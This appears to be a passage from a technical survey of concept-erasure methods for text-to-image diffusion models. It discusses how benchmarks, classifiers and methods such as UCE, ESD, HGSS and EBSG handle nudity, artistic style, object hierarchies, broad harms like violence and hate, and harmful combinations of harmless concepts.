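The three classifiers agreed on only 60 of the 143 censored works, flagging 5 and passing 55, and disagreed about the other 83. Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it seems more tolerant of nudity in general and no better at recognizing art. NudeNet and Private Detector flagged a larger share of female nudes than of male ones.

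Riccio and colleagues count every flagged artwork as a mistake, though they acknowledge that this is a simplification. Erasure tests make the opposite assumption, that every detected body part is a failure. One of the example nudity prompts in *Beyond Text Prompts* is a request for a painting of a female body by the seventeenth-century painter Artemisia Gentileschi. A model fails the test if it produces a nude in her style, but passes if it clothes the figure.

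Medical images raise the same problem. A leaflet on breast self-examination has to show a breast, and NudeNet labels the body part regardless of the picture's purpose. A method that removed a model's ability to illustrate such a leaflet would also score no worse on the usual retention check. Gong and colleagues consider COCO captions suitable for that check because they contain no unsafe concepts, but such captions can't show whether the method has removed legitimate nudes along with unsafe ones.

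A company that wants no nudity in its product can define nudity by a list of body parts and accept these losses. But a developer who wants to prevent pornography while keeping art and anatomy needs a different target, which the standard test doesn't measure.

### Brushwork and subject matter

Van Gogh is known for thick, swirling brushstrokes and for sunflowers, cypresses and night skies. A request to erase his style presumably concerns the brushstrokes. The style is gone if the edited model draws a vase of sunflowers as a smooth photograph, but not if it draws a truck in swirling strokes.

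The usual test prompts don't separate style from subject. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, the example prompts for Van Gogh are titles, such as "The Starry Night by Vincent van Gogh" and "The Yellow House by Vincent van Gogh". Each specifies a particular picture, with its subject as well as its brushwork. A model could stop producing recognizable Van Goghs for these prompts by changing either the subject or the brushwork.

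Style and objects also seem to be only partly separate inside the model. A model can lose the picture "Starry Night" and keep Van Gogh's style, but in Kim and colleagues' test, erasing the style also suppressed stars.

UnlearnCanvas, a 2024 benchmark that Lee and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both use, was built to separate style from subject. It contains images of 20 kinds of object, including dogs, towers and waterfalls, in each of 60 styles. Researchers train Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these images, erase one style, and then prompt the model for objects in various styles. One classifier checks both the style and the object. The next table gives results from Dai and colleagues' comparison.

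| Method | Erased style gone | Other styles still recognized | Objects still recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| Ablating Concepts | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

ESD removed the style and left the objects recognizable, which is what an artist would want. UCE removed the style equally well, but the classifier then recognized fewer than half of the objects. The two methods would have scored the same on a test of style removal alone.

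UnlearnCanvas separates style from subject more cleanly than ordinary training sets do. It shows every object equally often in every style, whereas an ordinary training set links Van Gogh's style to the subjects he favored. Even so, the styles in UnlearnCanvas include "Winter", "Meteor Shower" and "Glowing Sunset", which most people would call subjects.

### How well Van Gogh stands in for other artists

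Van Gogh also appears unusually often in the training data. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimate that a model needs 200 to 600 images of a person or style before it can imitate them. They put the number of Van Gogh images at 213,000, more than 350 times the top of that range.

Verma and colleagues looked for this threshold by comparing artists within existing models. Training many models, each with a different number of an artist's images, would be more direct, but they estimate that it would cost about $10 million for a single concept with 100,000 images. They took two sets of 400 styles, one classical and one modern, and searched the training captions for each name. Because a caption can mention an artist without the picture showing their work, they used a second model to discard images that didn't match. They then generated 1,000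 images per style, measured how closely these resembled the real ones, sorted the styles by their number of training images, and took the threshold to be the point where the resemblance jumps.

This method assumes that artists in a set are equally easy to learn from the same number of images, that the model learns equally from every image, and that no other factor affects both how often an artist appears and how well the model imitates them. Verma and colleagues tested the first assumption and found it held. The third is more doubtful, because a distinctive style might be both more popular and easier to copy, so the threshold is best read as a rough scale.

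The number of images an illustrator has in the training data gives a rough idea of whether erasure could protect them. If there are only 50, the model probably can't imitate the illustrator by name, so there is nothing to erase. It can imitate an illustrator with 1,000 images, though Van Gogh has about two hundred times as many.

Gong and colleagues erased the styles of Van Gogh and a modern artist, Kelly McKernan. For each erasure, they used LPIPS to measure how much images in the erased style changed, then subtracted how much images in other artists' styles changed. A higher result means a more selective edit.

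| Method | Van Gogh | Kelly McKernan |
|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| UCE | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| RECE | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Results for Van Gogh are a good guide to results for McKernan with the first three methods but a poor one with the other two, where testing only Van Gogh would have overestimated how well the methods serve a working artist. *Erasing with Precision* found the opposite problem, that Van Gogh's style returned more easily than Greg Rutkowski's when a prompt evoked the artist without a name. Both findings can be true, since they come from different measurements and each compares only two artists. Together they suggest that testing on Van Gogh can either overestimate or underestimate how well a method works for other artists.

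### What copyright protects

Papers often give copyright as the reason for erasing styles, but US copyright law generally does not protect a style itself. Under section 102(b) of the Copyright Act, the law protects expression but not ideas, according to a National Law Review account of the Copyright Office's work on AI. A particular painting is expression, but a way of applying paint that an artist can use for any subject is much closer to an idea.

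The U.S. Copyright Office applies the same principles to generated images. Its *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) states that AI outputs can be copyrighted only where a human author has determined "sufficient expressive elements". That conclusion concerns who can own a generated picture, not whether the picture infringes someone else's rights, but it also depends on specific expression.

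Verma and colleagues suggest that their threshold could provide evidence in copyright disputes. But the threshold measures imitation, not near-copies of particular pictures, so it is more useful for showing whether a model can imitate an artist.

Artists can still have good reasons to object to imitation, such as lost commissions, and to want the opt-out that Kumari and colleagues propose. But opting out and enforcing copyright need different tests. The Van Gogh test is better suited to an opt-out, which concerns an artist's brushwork across all subjects. A copyright test would use particular protected pictures and look for near-copies, as Kumari and colleagues did with their eight memorized images.

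### Kinds within kinds

Objects seem the clearest of the three, since people rarely disagree about what a dog is, but it can still be unclear how much to erase. A dog is a kind of mammal, and the category includes poodles, corgis and hundreds of other breeds. Someone erasing "dog" has to decide whether to erase the breeds too, and if so, the method has to find them.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELECT*, found that broad kinds are harder to erase reliably than specific ones. After erasing a concept, they copied the edited cross-attention layers into the original model one at a time and measured how much each reduced the target. If $p(u)$ is layer $u$'s share of the total reduction and $|U|$ is the number of layers, the spread of the effect is

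$$D = \frac{\exp\!\big(-\sum_{u} p(u)\log p(u)\big)}{|U|}$$

With 16 layers, $D$ is 1 if all layers contribute equally and 1/16 if only one contributes. The effect was more spread out for "dog" than for "corgi", and the success of erasing "dog" depended more on the choice of anchor. Across 100 concepts of each type, celebrities had the most concentrated effects and were the easiest to erase, while the effects for objects and styles were more spread out. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation, so the spread may not be what makes a concept hard to erase. Still, a name with one referent is plausibly easier to erase than a word for many different-looking animals.

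*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tests kinds and subkinds systematically with a benchmark called SEE, which sorts 79 everyday objects from COCO into 11 broader classes such as vehicles, food and furniture. Each prompt names an object and can add one of three sizes, one of three colors and one of three materials, but can omit any of these. This gives $4^3 = 64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in all, ranging from "car" to "small red wooden car".

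In one experiment, the researchers erased a broad class, such as "vehicle", and then prompted for its members, such as "car" or "red car". They used CLIP to check whether the images showed the broad class. With the unedited model, 91.7% did, averaged over the 11 classes. With MACE, the best of the six methods tested, 81.3% still did. For seven classes, including animals, food and vehicles, the figure stayed above 80% with every method. It was lower for kitchen items and indoor objects, at 57% to 66%.

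This result is less surprising given that the methods change what the model does with the word "vehicle", and "car" is a different word with its own embedding. A developer who erases "weapon" presumably expects that to cover guns and knives without having to list them all, though one could argue that a developer who wants cars gone should erase "car".

Listing the variants does help if they are erased one after another. When all 63 variants of "couch", such as "red couch" and "large couch", were erased at once, the models kept drawing couches. Erasing them progressively worked much better, although models edited with RECE and MACE still produced couch-like objects.

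The boundary is also hard to draw because erasing one concept can remove others that should survive. Erasing "blue couch", for example, stopped the models from drawing a blue chair. Across all the concepts that should have survived, the share that CLIP recognized fell from 92.2% in the unedited model to 66.9% with UCE, the best method on this measure, and 53.3% with the worst.

Attributes cause a further problem, because erasing an object can transfer its attributes to another object. After "couch" was erased, a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Attention maps from a similar case suggest how this happens. The attention for "wooden" moved from an erased bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird. The unedited model already gave the second object the wrong attribute in 35.0% of cases, and erasure raised this to between 52.1% and 61.1%.

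The SEE results apply to objects and to attributes that a model can check automatically. Some of the combinations are odd because every object comes in every material, but the unedited model still drew most of them, so the prompts were not too strange to test. The standard objects rarely test whether a method can erase a concept along with its subkinds. English springer is a single breed of dog and tench a single species of fish, so erasing them doesn't show whether a method could erase "dog" or "fish".

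### Looking up the subkinds

Dai and colleagues address the problem by giving the erasure procedure a hierarchy of words. Their method, HGSS (Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery), leaves the model's weights alone and edits the text embedding of each prompt. It builds on Semantic Surgery, which looks for phrases in the prompt that resemble the target and subtracts them:

$$\tilde c = c - \alpha\sum_k \omega_k\,\big[E(t_k)-E(\varnothing)\big]$$

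Here $c$ is the prompt's embedding, $E$ is the text encoder, $t_k$ are the phrases to erase, $\omega_k$ are weights that add up to one, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The formula works only if the procedure picks the right phrases. Semantic Surgery relies on CLIP similarity, so with "mammal" as the target, it misses the poodle in "a poodle running in the park".

HGSS first searches the prompt for the target's name. If the name isn't there, it uses WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. WordNet lists a poodle as a kind of dog and a dog as a kind of mammal, so HGSS adds "poodle" to the phrases to erase. HGSS excludes very general words such as "object" and "entity" because they would make cars and apples count as related. For names that WordNet lacks, such as those of many styles, HGSS uses CLIP similarity instead.

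HGSS also checks the whole phrase when a word is part of a compound. It erases "bat" as a mammal only if the full phrase also names a kind of mammal, so it leaves "a baseball bat on the kitchen counter" intact.

In a second stage, during the first 60% of the denoising steps, HGSS adjusts the embedding three times so that the attention for each remaining adjective stays with its noun. This makes generation take about 1.3 times as long as with Semantic Surgery.

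The next table shows how often members of an erased class still appeared on SEE. The averages cover all 11 classes.

| Erased class | Unedited | MACE | Semantic Surgery | HGSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 92.6% | 89.7% | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| Vehicles | 95.7% | 91.6% | 21.1% | 6.3% |
| Kitchen items | 94.5% | 58.9% | 29.0% | 19.0% |
| Indoor objects | 86.0% | 57.4% | 31.5% | 25.5% |
| Average | 91.65% | 81.34% | 29.54% | 10.02% |

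Most of the gain over Semantic Surgery comes from the word hierarchy, which on its own lowered the average from 29.54% to 12.19%. The second stage alone lowered it only to 29.40%. Kitchen items and indoor objects improved least. Many of them have compound names, and Dai and colleagues attribute the smaller improvement to the conservative rule for baseball bats. HGSS also reduced the share of attributes that moved to the wrong object from 82.2% with Semantic Surgery to 38.3%, close to the unedited model's 35.0%.

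The evidence on what HGSS preserves is mixed. On SEE, CLIP recognized only 30.0% of the concepts that should have survived, compared with 53% to 67% for the methods that edit weights. Dai and colleagues caution that the two groups were tested on differently constructed sets of concepts, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a method that damages many images will also look good at preventing evasion, and 30.0% is low enough that this could be true of HGSS. HGSS did better on UnlearnCanvas, where the classifier still recognized the other objects 94.6% of the time after one was erased.

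WordNet records agreed classifications, such as that a poodle is a mammal, but it is much less help in deciding what counts as nudity or as a painter's style. When Dai and colleagues use HGSS to erase nudity, they anchor the edit on the requested concept itself. This left 25 detections on I2P, compared with 46 for Semantic Surgery, but the developer still has to decide whether a painted nude or a bare foot should count as nudity.

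## Violence, hate and other broad categories

A narrow concept, such as Pikachu, hardly varies in appearance, and most people ask for it by name. A broad concept covers many different scenes, and people can ask for it in many ways. Violence is broad because it includes bloodshed, gunfights and riots, which don't look much alike. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which existing methods remove the blood but leave the gunfights and riots.

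Hate poses a different problem because hateful text often gives a model nothing hateful to draw. In *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) note that a prompt about discrimination may produce only a picture of a person. They also gave Stable Diffusion 500 highly toxic sentences from the forum 4chan, many of which were opinions with little visual detail. Human annotators found nudity, violence or horror in 23% of the resulting images, compared with 41% of the images from I2P prompts, few of which are toxic. The annotators labeled only those three themes, so some of the other images may also have been hateful.

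Researchers also leave out some concepts because they are hard to score. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) included hateful and political images but left out illegal activities to make unsafe images easier to identify. The evaluation with the three themes, by an overlapping team, covers none of these categories. It leaves out politically and legally sensitive topics partly because they are hard to detect and annotate reliably.

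### How scorers decide

The Q16 classifier compares an image's CLIP embedding with learned prompts and flags the image as inappropriate if its score passes a threshold. It doesn't identify the kind of harm, so if a hate prompt produces a picture that is bloody but not hateful, the image may be counted as a failure of erasure. A hateful caricature that Q16 misses is counted as a success.

A vision-language model can answer a more specific question. Chen and colleagues asked one whether an image showed a theme, using a list of keywords, and counted the image if the probability of "yes" was above 50%. The model found 95% of the images that human annotators had labeled as horror, compared with 16% for a classifier built to detect unsafe images, but about a quarter of the images the model flagged were false alarms.

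*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with written rules for each category. The model labels each image as safe, a partial violation, a full violation or not relevant. For hate, a swastika shown approvingly or a mocking caricature of a protected group is a full violation, and an unfriendly crowd with no clear target is a partial one. An image is not relevant if it contains nothing from the category's domain, which for hate includes people, groups and discriminatory symbols.

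Their success rate counts both safe images and partial violations as successes. This is lenient for nudity, where a topless person wearing trousers is a partial violation. It is easier to defend for self-harm, where a partial violation can be a sad figure alone in the dark.

Irrelevant images count as failures, so a method can't score well by ruining every picture. But this also counts harmless images as failures, such as a landscape drawn in response to a hateful prompt. With Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting, full violations on the self-harm prompts fell from 55% to 8%, but the success rate was only 5% because 87% of the images were irrelevant. A low success rate can therefore mean either that a method fails to remove the harm or that it removes too much else.

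### How methods built for the standard concepts perform

Chen and colleagues tested 13 methods. The table gives the percentage reduction in images of each theme on the I2P prompts, and negative numbers mean an increase. MACE and Ablating Concepts learned each theme from 1,000 images, and the other methods used one or two keywords, such as "violence" and "blood".

| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
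|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 72 | 15 | 7 |
| ESD-x | 48 | 35 | 17 |
| UCE | 49 | 41 | 11 |
| MACE | 65 | 64 | −15 |
| Ablating Concepts | 48 | 79 | 26 |
| AdvUnlearn | 82 | 78 | 44 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 94 | 95 | 82 |

Success on nudity did not reliably predict success on the other themes. ESD-u removed most of the nudity but little of the violence, while Ablating Concepts did better on violence than on nudity. Horror was the hardest theme for every method in the table. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because pictures often convey horror through mood and symbols. Safe Latent Diffusion did best but damaged ordinary images more. Its FID on everyday captions after erasing horror was 27.4, compared with 16.8 for ESD-u.

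The methods' settings may explain part of this pattern. Chen and colleagues used the settings that each method's original paper suggested, but they think methods that change the weights need different settings for different concepts. ESD-u might therefore remove more violence if it were tuned for violence.

Kil and colleagues tested all seven I2P categories, erasing one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The next table gives the success rates in percent. TRCE is a 2025 method that edits the weights in two stages, and EBSG (Example-Based Spatial Guidance) is Kil and colleagues' own method.

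| Category | Unedited | UCE | RECE | SAFREE | TRCE | EBSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 68.3 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 83.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Violence | 36.7 | 36.7 | 65.0 | 73.3 | 68.3 | 88.3 |
| Shocking | 15.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 81.7 | 75.0 | 93.3 |
| Self-harm | 43.3 | 43.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 58.3 |
| Illegal activity | 31.7 | 28.3 | 13.3 | 35.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Harassment | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 | 28.3 | 51.7 | 63.3 |
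| Hate | 25.0 | 25.0 | 28.3 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| Average | 35.0 | 33.8 | 37.6 | 54.5 | 64.8 | 73.6 |

UCE did no better on average than the unedited model. SAFREE did well on sexual, violent and shocking content, but barely beat the unedited model on illegal activity and harassment, and did worse on self-harm. RECE's 13.3% for illegal activity is misleading, because only 1.7% of its images were full violations and 85% were irrelevant. Each category has 60 prompts, so one image changes a result by 1.7 percentage points.

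The *EMMA* benchmark supports the same conclusion, since MACE prevented far fewer unsafe images when prompts described the content at length than when they named the category.

### Several prototypes for one concept

Cai and colleagues argue that methods fail on broad concepts because they represent them with a single signal. Their own method uses several, which they call prototypes, and finds them as follows:

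1. For each category, it builds 400 prompts that contain the concept and a matching version of each without it. One pair describes the same couple in the same dressing room, first nude and then in casual clothes.
2. The model generates four images from each prompt, and CLIP turns them into vectors. Subtracting the vectors of the harmless images from those of the matching harmful ones leaves the difference that the concept makes.
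3. A clustering algorithm sorts these differences into 16 groups. The center of each group is a prototype.
4. For each prototype, the method learns a short sequence of artificial token vectors whose CLIP text embedding points in the same direction. This gives the image model a "prompt" for something that may have no name.

When a user enters a prompt $c$, the method finds the most similar prototype $p$. If the similarity passes a threshold, the sampler moves toward the prompt and away from the prototype at each step:

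$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t) + \alpha\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big] - \beta\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)\big]$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two pushes. Only one prototype applies to each prompt, so a scene with both a gunfight and a riot gets a correction for at most one of them.

Cai and colleagues pooled the prototypes for all seven categories and ran the I2P prompts. The table shows the percentage of images that Q16 flagged.

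| Category | Unedited | ESD | SAFREE | TRCE | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 54.5 | 16.4 | 5.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Violence | 40.1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| Shocking | 42.1 | 16.1 | 13.7 | 8.2 | 10.1 |
| Self-harm | 35.5 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| Illegal activity | 19.4 | 16.7 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| Harassment | 19.7 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Hate | 21.2 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
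| Overall | 35.6 | 12.2 | 8.8 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The prototypes gave the best overall result, but beat TRCE by only half a percentage point. ESD did slightly better on hate, although it uses a single direction. ESD also cut flagged violence by 84%, whereas ESD-u cut it by only 15% in Chen and colleagues' test. Cai and colleagues copied the ESD figures from the TRCE paper, so the erased words, training settings and scorer may all differ between the two results. Published figures can support either the claim that standard methods fail on violence or the claim that they succeed.

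Varying the number of prototypes gives more direct evidence for using several. For both sexual and shocking content, going from one prototype to 16 reduced the number of flagged images. It also made images match their prompts less well, so part of the reduction may come from a general loss of accuracy. With 32 or more prototypes, the match largely recovered and the erasure remained effective.

Cai and colleagues looked for the vocabulary words closest to each prototype to see what it had captured. The prototypes for violence include riots, police and blood, but also bars and contact sports. Several prototypes for hate are close to "patriotic", "americafirst" and "ussoccer", others are close to "graffiti" and "stencil", and only a few are close to "hate" itself. Some prototypes for harassment are close to "laughter" and "smiles", and one for shocking content is close to "nigerians" and "blackhistorymonth".

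These similarities are low, so the words are only a rough guide. They suggest that the method learned what images for hate prompts tend to contain, and that much of this is not hateful. Steering away from flags and murals could lower the Q16 score on hate prompts but also harm harmless requests, such as one for an Independence Day parade. Cai and colleagues report general measures of image quality, but no tests on harmless requests like this one and no human ratings of whether the images for hate prompts were still hateful.

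### A list of harms with a substitute for each

EBSG lists the parts of a broad concept explicitly. A language model drafts the list for each category, and the researchers edit it lightly. Violence has four parts, which Kil and colleagues call families: blood and gore, weapon attacks, physical combat and severe distress. Each family has short phrases for the harm, harmless substitutes and a few example images. For example, "handshake" replaces "knife attack", and "friendly chat" replaces "brutal fight".

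The method then makes three decisions while the image forms. The first is *when* to intervene. At each step, it compares the direction in which the user's prompt $c$ pushes the image with the direction of the harmful category $h$:

$$\mathrm{CAS}_h(t)=\cos\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing),\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big)$$

Once this similarity passes a threshold, the correction stays on for the remaining steps.

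To locate where to intervene, EBSG then uses cross-attention to find the parts of the image that respond to each family's phrases or example images, and assigns each position to the family with the strongest response. The example images help when a prompt implies something harmful without naming it.

Finally, it decides *how* to change each part. With $h_f$ as family $f$'s harmful phrases, $a_f$ as its substitutes and $M_f$ as the mask for its positions, the corrected prediction is

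$$\hat\epsilon^{\,\text{safe}}=\hat\epsilon+s\sum_f M_f\odot\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,a_f)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,h_f)\big]$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is the ordinary guided prediction and $s$ sets the strength. A region that is turning into a knife attack moves toward a handshake, and the rest of the scene changes much less.

This makes it practical to decide what should replace violence, because the developer chooses a substitute for each kind instead of one for all of it. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list, and Kil and colleagues advise that each family should be visually distinguishable. Because the method splits a broad concept into several narrower ones, it is best suited to harms that people can divide by how they look.

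The families account for only part of its success. When Kil and colleagues merged each category's families into one, the average success rate fell from 73.6% to 67.6%, still above TRCE's 64.8%. The merger made no difference for sexual content but lowered the success rate for self-harm by 11.6 points. Intervening at every step, instead of deciding when to start, reduced the average to 63.8%.

### Erasing all seven categories at once

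The best evidence that erasure methods can generalize to broad harms comes from the experiment in which Kil and colleagues erased all seven categories together. EBSG's average success rate barely changed, from 73.6% to 73.1%, while SAFREE's fell from 54.5% to 41.9%. Averaging the labels over the categories shows what happened:

| Method | Success | Full violation | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
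| SAFREE, one category at a time | 54.5 | 41.9 | 3.6 |
| SAFREE, all seven together | 41.9 | 28.1 | 30.0 |
| EBSG, one category at a time | 73.6 | 12.1 | 14.3 |
| EBSG, all seven together | 73.1 | 7.9 | 19.1 |

SAFREE produced fewer full violations overall when it erased everything together, but its success rate fell because many more of its images were irrelevant. By category, full violations rose from 17% to 68% for shocking content and fell from 70% to 13% for harassment.

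EBSG's stable average also hides changes in some categories. Its success rate rose from 46.7% to 65.0% for illegal activity but fell from 66.7% to 58.3% for hate, where full violations increased from 17% to 27%. TRCE was stable too, going from 64.8% to 66.9%. Among the other methods compared, SAFREE had the steepest fall.

Tuning explains part of EBSG's lead. Its main results for erasing one category at a time use different settings for each category. With the same settings for every category, its average was 66.0%, better than TRCE by five images out of 420. The method needs little manual work on its lists, though. Unedited lists from a language model, with one harmful phrase and one substitute per family, gave an average of 69.8%.

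EBSG also works on newer models. It raised average success from 41.2% to 65.0% on Stable Diffusion 3 and from 50.2% to 80.5% on FLUX.1-dev. It did much worse on a separate set of prompts that use metaphors to evoke violence. On Stable Diffusion 3, 72 of 100 images from these prompts were still full violations, compared with all 100 before erasure. On FLUX.1-dev, the number fell from 98 to 20. EBSG also takes 5.3 times as long per image as ordinary generation with Stable Diffusion 1.4.

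Erasure methods can generalize well beyond nudity when someone describes the target in enough detail. The results are strongest for violence and shocking content, whose parts are easy to see.

### Whether the hate is gone

When erasing one category at a time, EBSG improved on SAFREE most for hate and harassment. Full violations fell from 73% to 17% for hate and from 73% to 15% for harassment. The images also became less objectionable by a second measure. When Kil and colleagues ran Q16 on the same images, the share flagged fell from 63% to 10% for hate and from 53% to 28% for harassment.

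Q16 and the vision-language judge disagree about other categories. On the self-harm prompts, Q16 flagged 22% of SAFREE's images and 55% of EBSG's, while the judge found full violations in 62% of SAFREE's and 28% of EBSG's. Across the six categories other than sexual content, Q16 flagged an average of 28% of SAFREE's images and 31% of EBSG's. Kil and colleagues warn that Q16 can classify ruined images as safe, but this cannot explain much of SAFREE's good score, since the judge rated nearly all of its images as relevant. EBSG's overall lead depends on trusting the judge over Q16.

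Human ratings give some reason to trust the judge. Twenty volunteers rated images from the unedited model, SAFREE and EBSG, and 328 images received at least three votes. The table compares the judge's labels with the majority vote, first for all four labels and then with safe and partial combined, as they are in the success rate.

| Category | Same label (%) | Same after combining safe and partial (%) |
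|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 83.7 | 93.0 |
| Violence | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Illegal activity | 60.5 | 88.4 |
| Self-harm | 61.5 | 82.1 |
| Hate | 57.1 | 78.6 |
| Shocking | 52.4 | 76.2 |
| Harassment | 45.0 | 70.0 |

Across all the images, the judge recognized 32 of the 34 that people considered full violations, but it also applied that label to 53 images that people put in another category. The judge's figures for harm in the unedited model's images are therefore probably too high, and some of the improvement may come from removing content that people didn't consider a serious violation.

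This is weaker evidence for hate than for nudity. There were only 42 hate images and 40 harassment images, and Kil and colleagues don't report how many serious violations the judge missed in each category. The volunteers also worked from a shortened version of the judge's rules. Their agreement with the judge shows that it applies those rules much as people do, but not that the rules cover everything hateful. If neither the judge nor the volunteers recognized a coded extremist symbol, both could call an image containing it safe.

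The choice of prompts also limits the result. For each category, Kil and colleagues used the 60 I2P prompts with the highest Q16 toxicity scores. This favors hate that a classifier can already detect, so the result doesn't show how well EBSG handles hate prompts whose images get low Q16 scores.

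## Harm that arises when harmless things are combined

Compositional harm arises when things that are harmless on their own appear together in one image. Most people see nothing wrong with a picture of a child or a picture of a glass of wine, but a picture of a child drinking the wine shows underage drinking. Broad categories like violence are hard to erase because they cover so many scenes. A harmful combination can be quite specific, but neither of its parts is a sensible target, because erasing "child" or "wine" would also remove many harmless pictures.

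Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, state the condition formally. Let $V=\{v_1,\dots,v_n\}$ be a set of concepts and $G(V)$ the image that a system generates from all of them together. The function $F$ stands for an ideal judge that returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The harm is compositional if

$$\big(\forall v_i\in V,\; F(v_i)=1\big)\;\wedge\;F(G(V))=0.$$

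The definition requires every part to pass on its own and the joint image to fail. It assumes that $F$ matches both platform policies and human judgment, and therefore that the two agree. The set $V$ lists only what appears in the image, not who does what to whom.

Their examples include a syringe with white powder, which suggests drug use, and a child in an arcade, which they read as underage gambling. Larger sets of objects, such as a bent spoon, a lit candle and a tourniquet, can likewise suggest that someone is preparing drugs. Images can also supply part of the combination. In an example from *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept both text and images, the model receives a picture of someone washing a puppy with pet shampoo, a picture of a bleach bottle, and an instruction to replace the shampoo with the object in the second picture.

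Nobody can review every combination in advance. A model that can draw 1,000 things can draw 499,500 pairs of them and about 166 million sets of three, nearly all of them harmless. Existing ways of sorting concepts don't help much. Kim and colleagues divide the concepts that tend to appear with an erased target into harmful ones, which should also be erased, and harmless ones, which should be kept. Wine belongs in the harmless group unless the image shows a child holding a glass of it.

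### A small example with invented numbers

UCE and similar methods edit matrices inside the model, and a small example shows why this makes it hard to erase a pair of concepts while keeping each one. Suppose the text encoder represents "child" as $a=(1,0)$, "wine" as $b=(0,1)$ and the two together as their sum, $(1,1)$. The model's original matrix is the identity, so it leaves every vector unchanged. The developer wants a new matrix $W$ that keeps $a$ and $b$ as they are and sends $a+b$ to $(0,0)$.

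No matrix can do this. Multiplication by a matrix is linear, so

$$W(a+b)=Wa+Wb=a+b=(1,1).$$

An edit that keeps both parts exactly must also keep the pair.

UCE's formula would settle for a compromise. If the developer gives the three wishes equal weight, it minimizes $\|W(a+b)\|^2+\|Wa-a\|^2+\|Wb-b\|^2$, and the solution is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&-1/3\\-1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The pair now goes to $(1/3,1/3)$, so a third of it remains, and "child" goes to $(2/3,-1/3)$. A request for a child therefore produces a weaker signal for a child and a push away from wine. Giving the erasure more weight makes this worse, because "child" approaches $(1/2,-1/2)$ as the pair approaches $(0,0)$.

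Exact erasure becomes possible if the encoder gives the pair a component that neither part has. Suppose each vector has a third coordinate, which is 0 for the parts and 0.1 for the pair. The new matrix can then keep both parts and use the third coordinate to cancel the pair. To turn 0.1 into $(-1,-1)$, it has to map one unit of the third coordinate to $(-10,-10)$ in the first two.

But other prompts may contain a little of the same component. If "a child with a glass of milk" has 0.05 of it, the edit subtracts half a unit of "child" and half a unit of "wine" from this harmless request. If the pair's extra component were 1 instead of 0.1, the same request would lose only 0.05 of each. A linear edit can therefore erase a pair more cleanly when the encoder represents that pair more distinctly.

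### How far real models resemble the example

The assumption that a pair is roughly the sum of its parts has some support. *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023) found that CLIP's embeddings of composite concepts are often close to a sum of one vector per part, although these vectors aren't the embeddings of the words themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP's embeddings of pictures of a harmful pair tended to lie near or between those of pictures of its two parts and didn't form a clearly separate cluster. Their plots of FLUX.1's attention highlighted the individual things in the picture but showed no distinct sign of the harmful combination.

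Real encoders also add a term to the sum that depends on the combination of words. In Stable Diffusion, the vector for "wine" after "a child drinking" differs somewhat from the vector for "wine" on its own, and that difference could serve as the third number in the example. The example also covers only edits to a single matrix. A method that trains many layers can use the nonlinear steps between them, where the effect of a pair need not equal the sum of the two separate effects.

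Nonlinear methods still face a limit when concepts overlap, according to a theorem that Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, prove under certain assumptions:

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region of internal activity that other concepts also occupy, and $\varepsilon$ is the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. The quantity $\gamma$ measures how far the edit shifts the activity for other concepts' prompts, and the constant $L$ describes how sharply the content of images can change when the activity shifts. If the erasure is perfect ($\varepsilon=0$), any overlap means some damage to other concepts.

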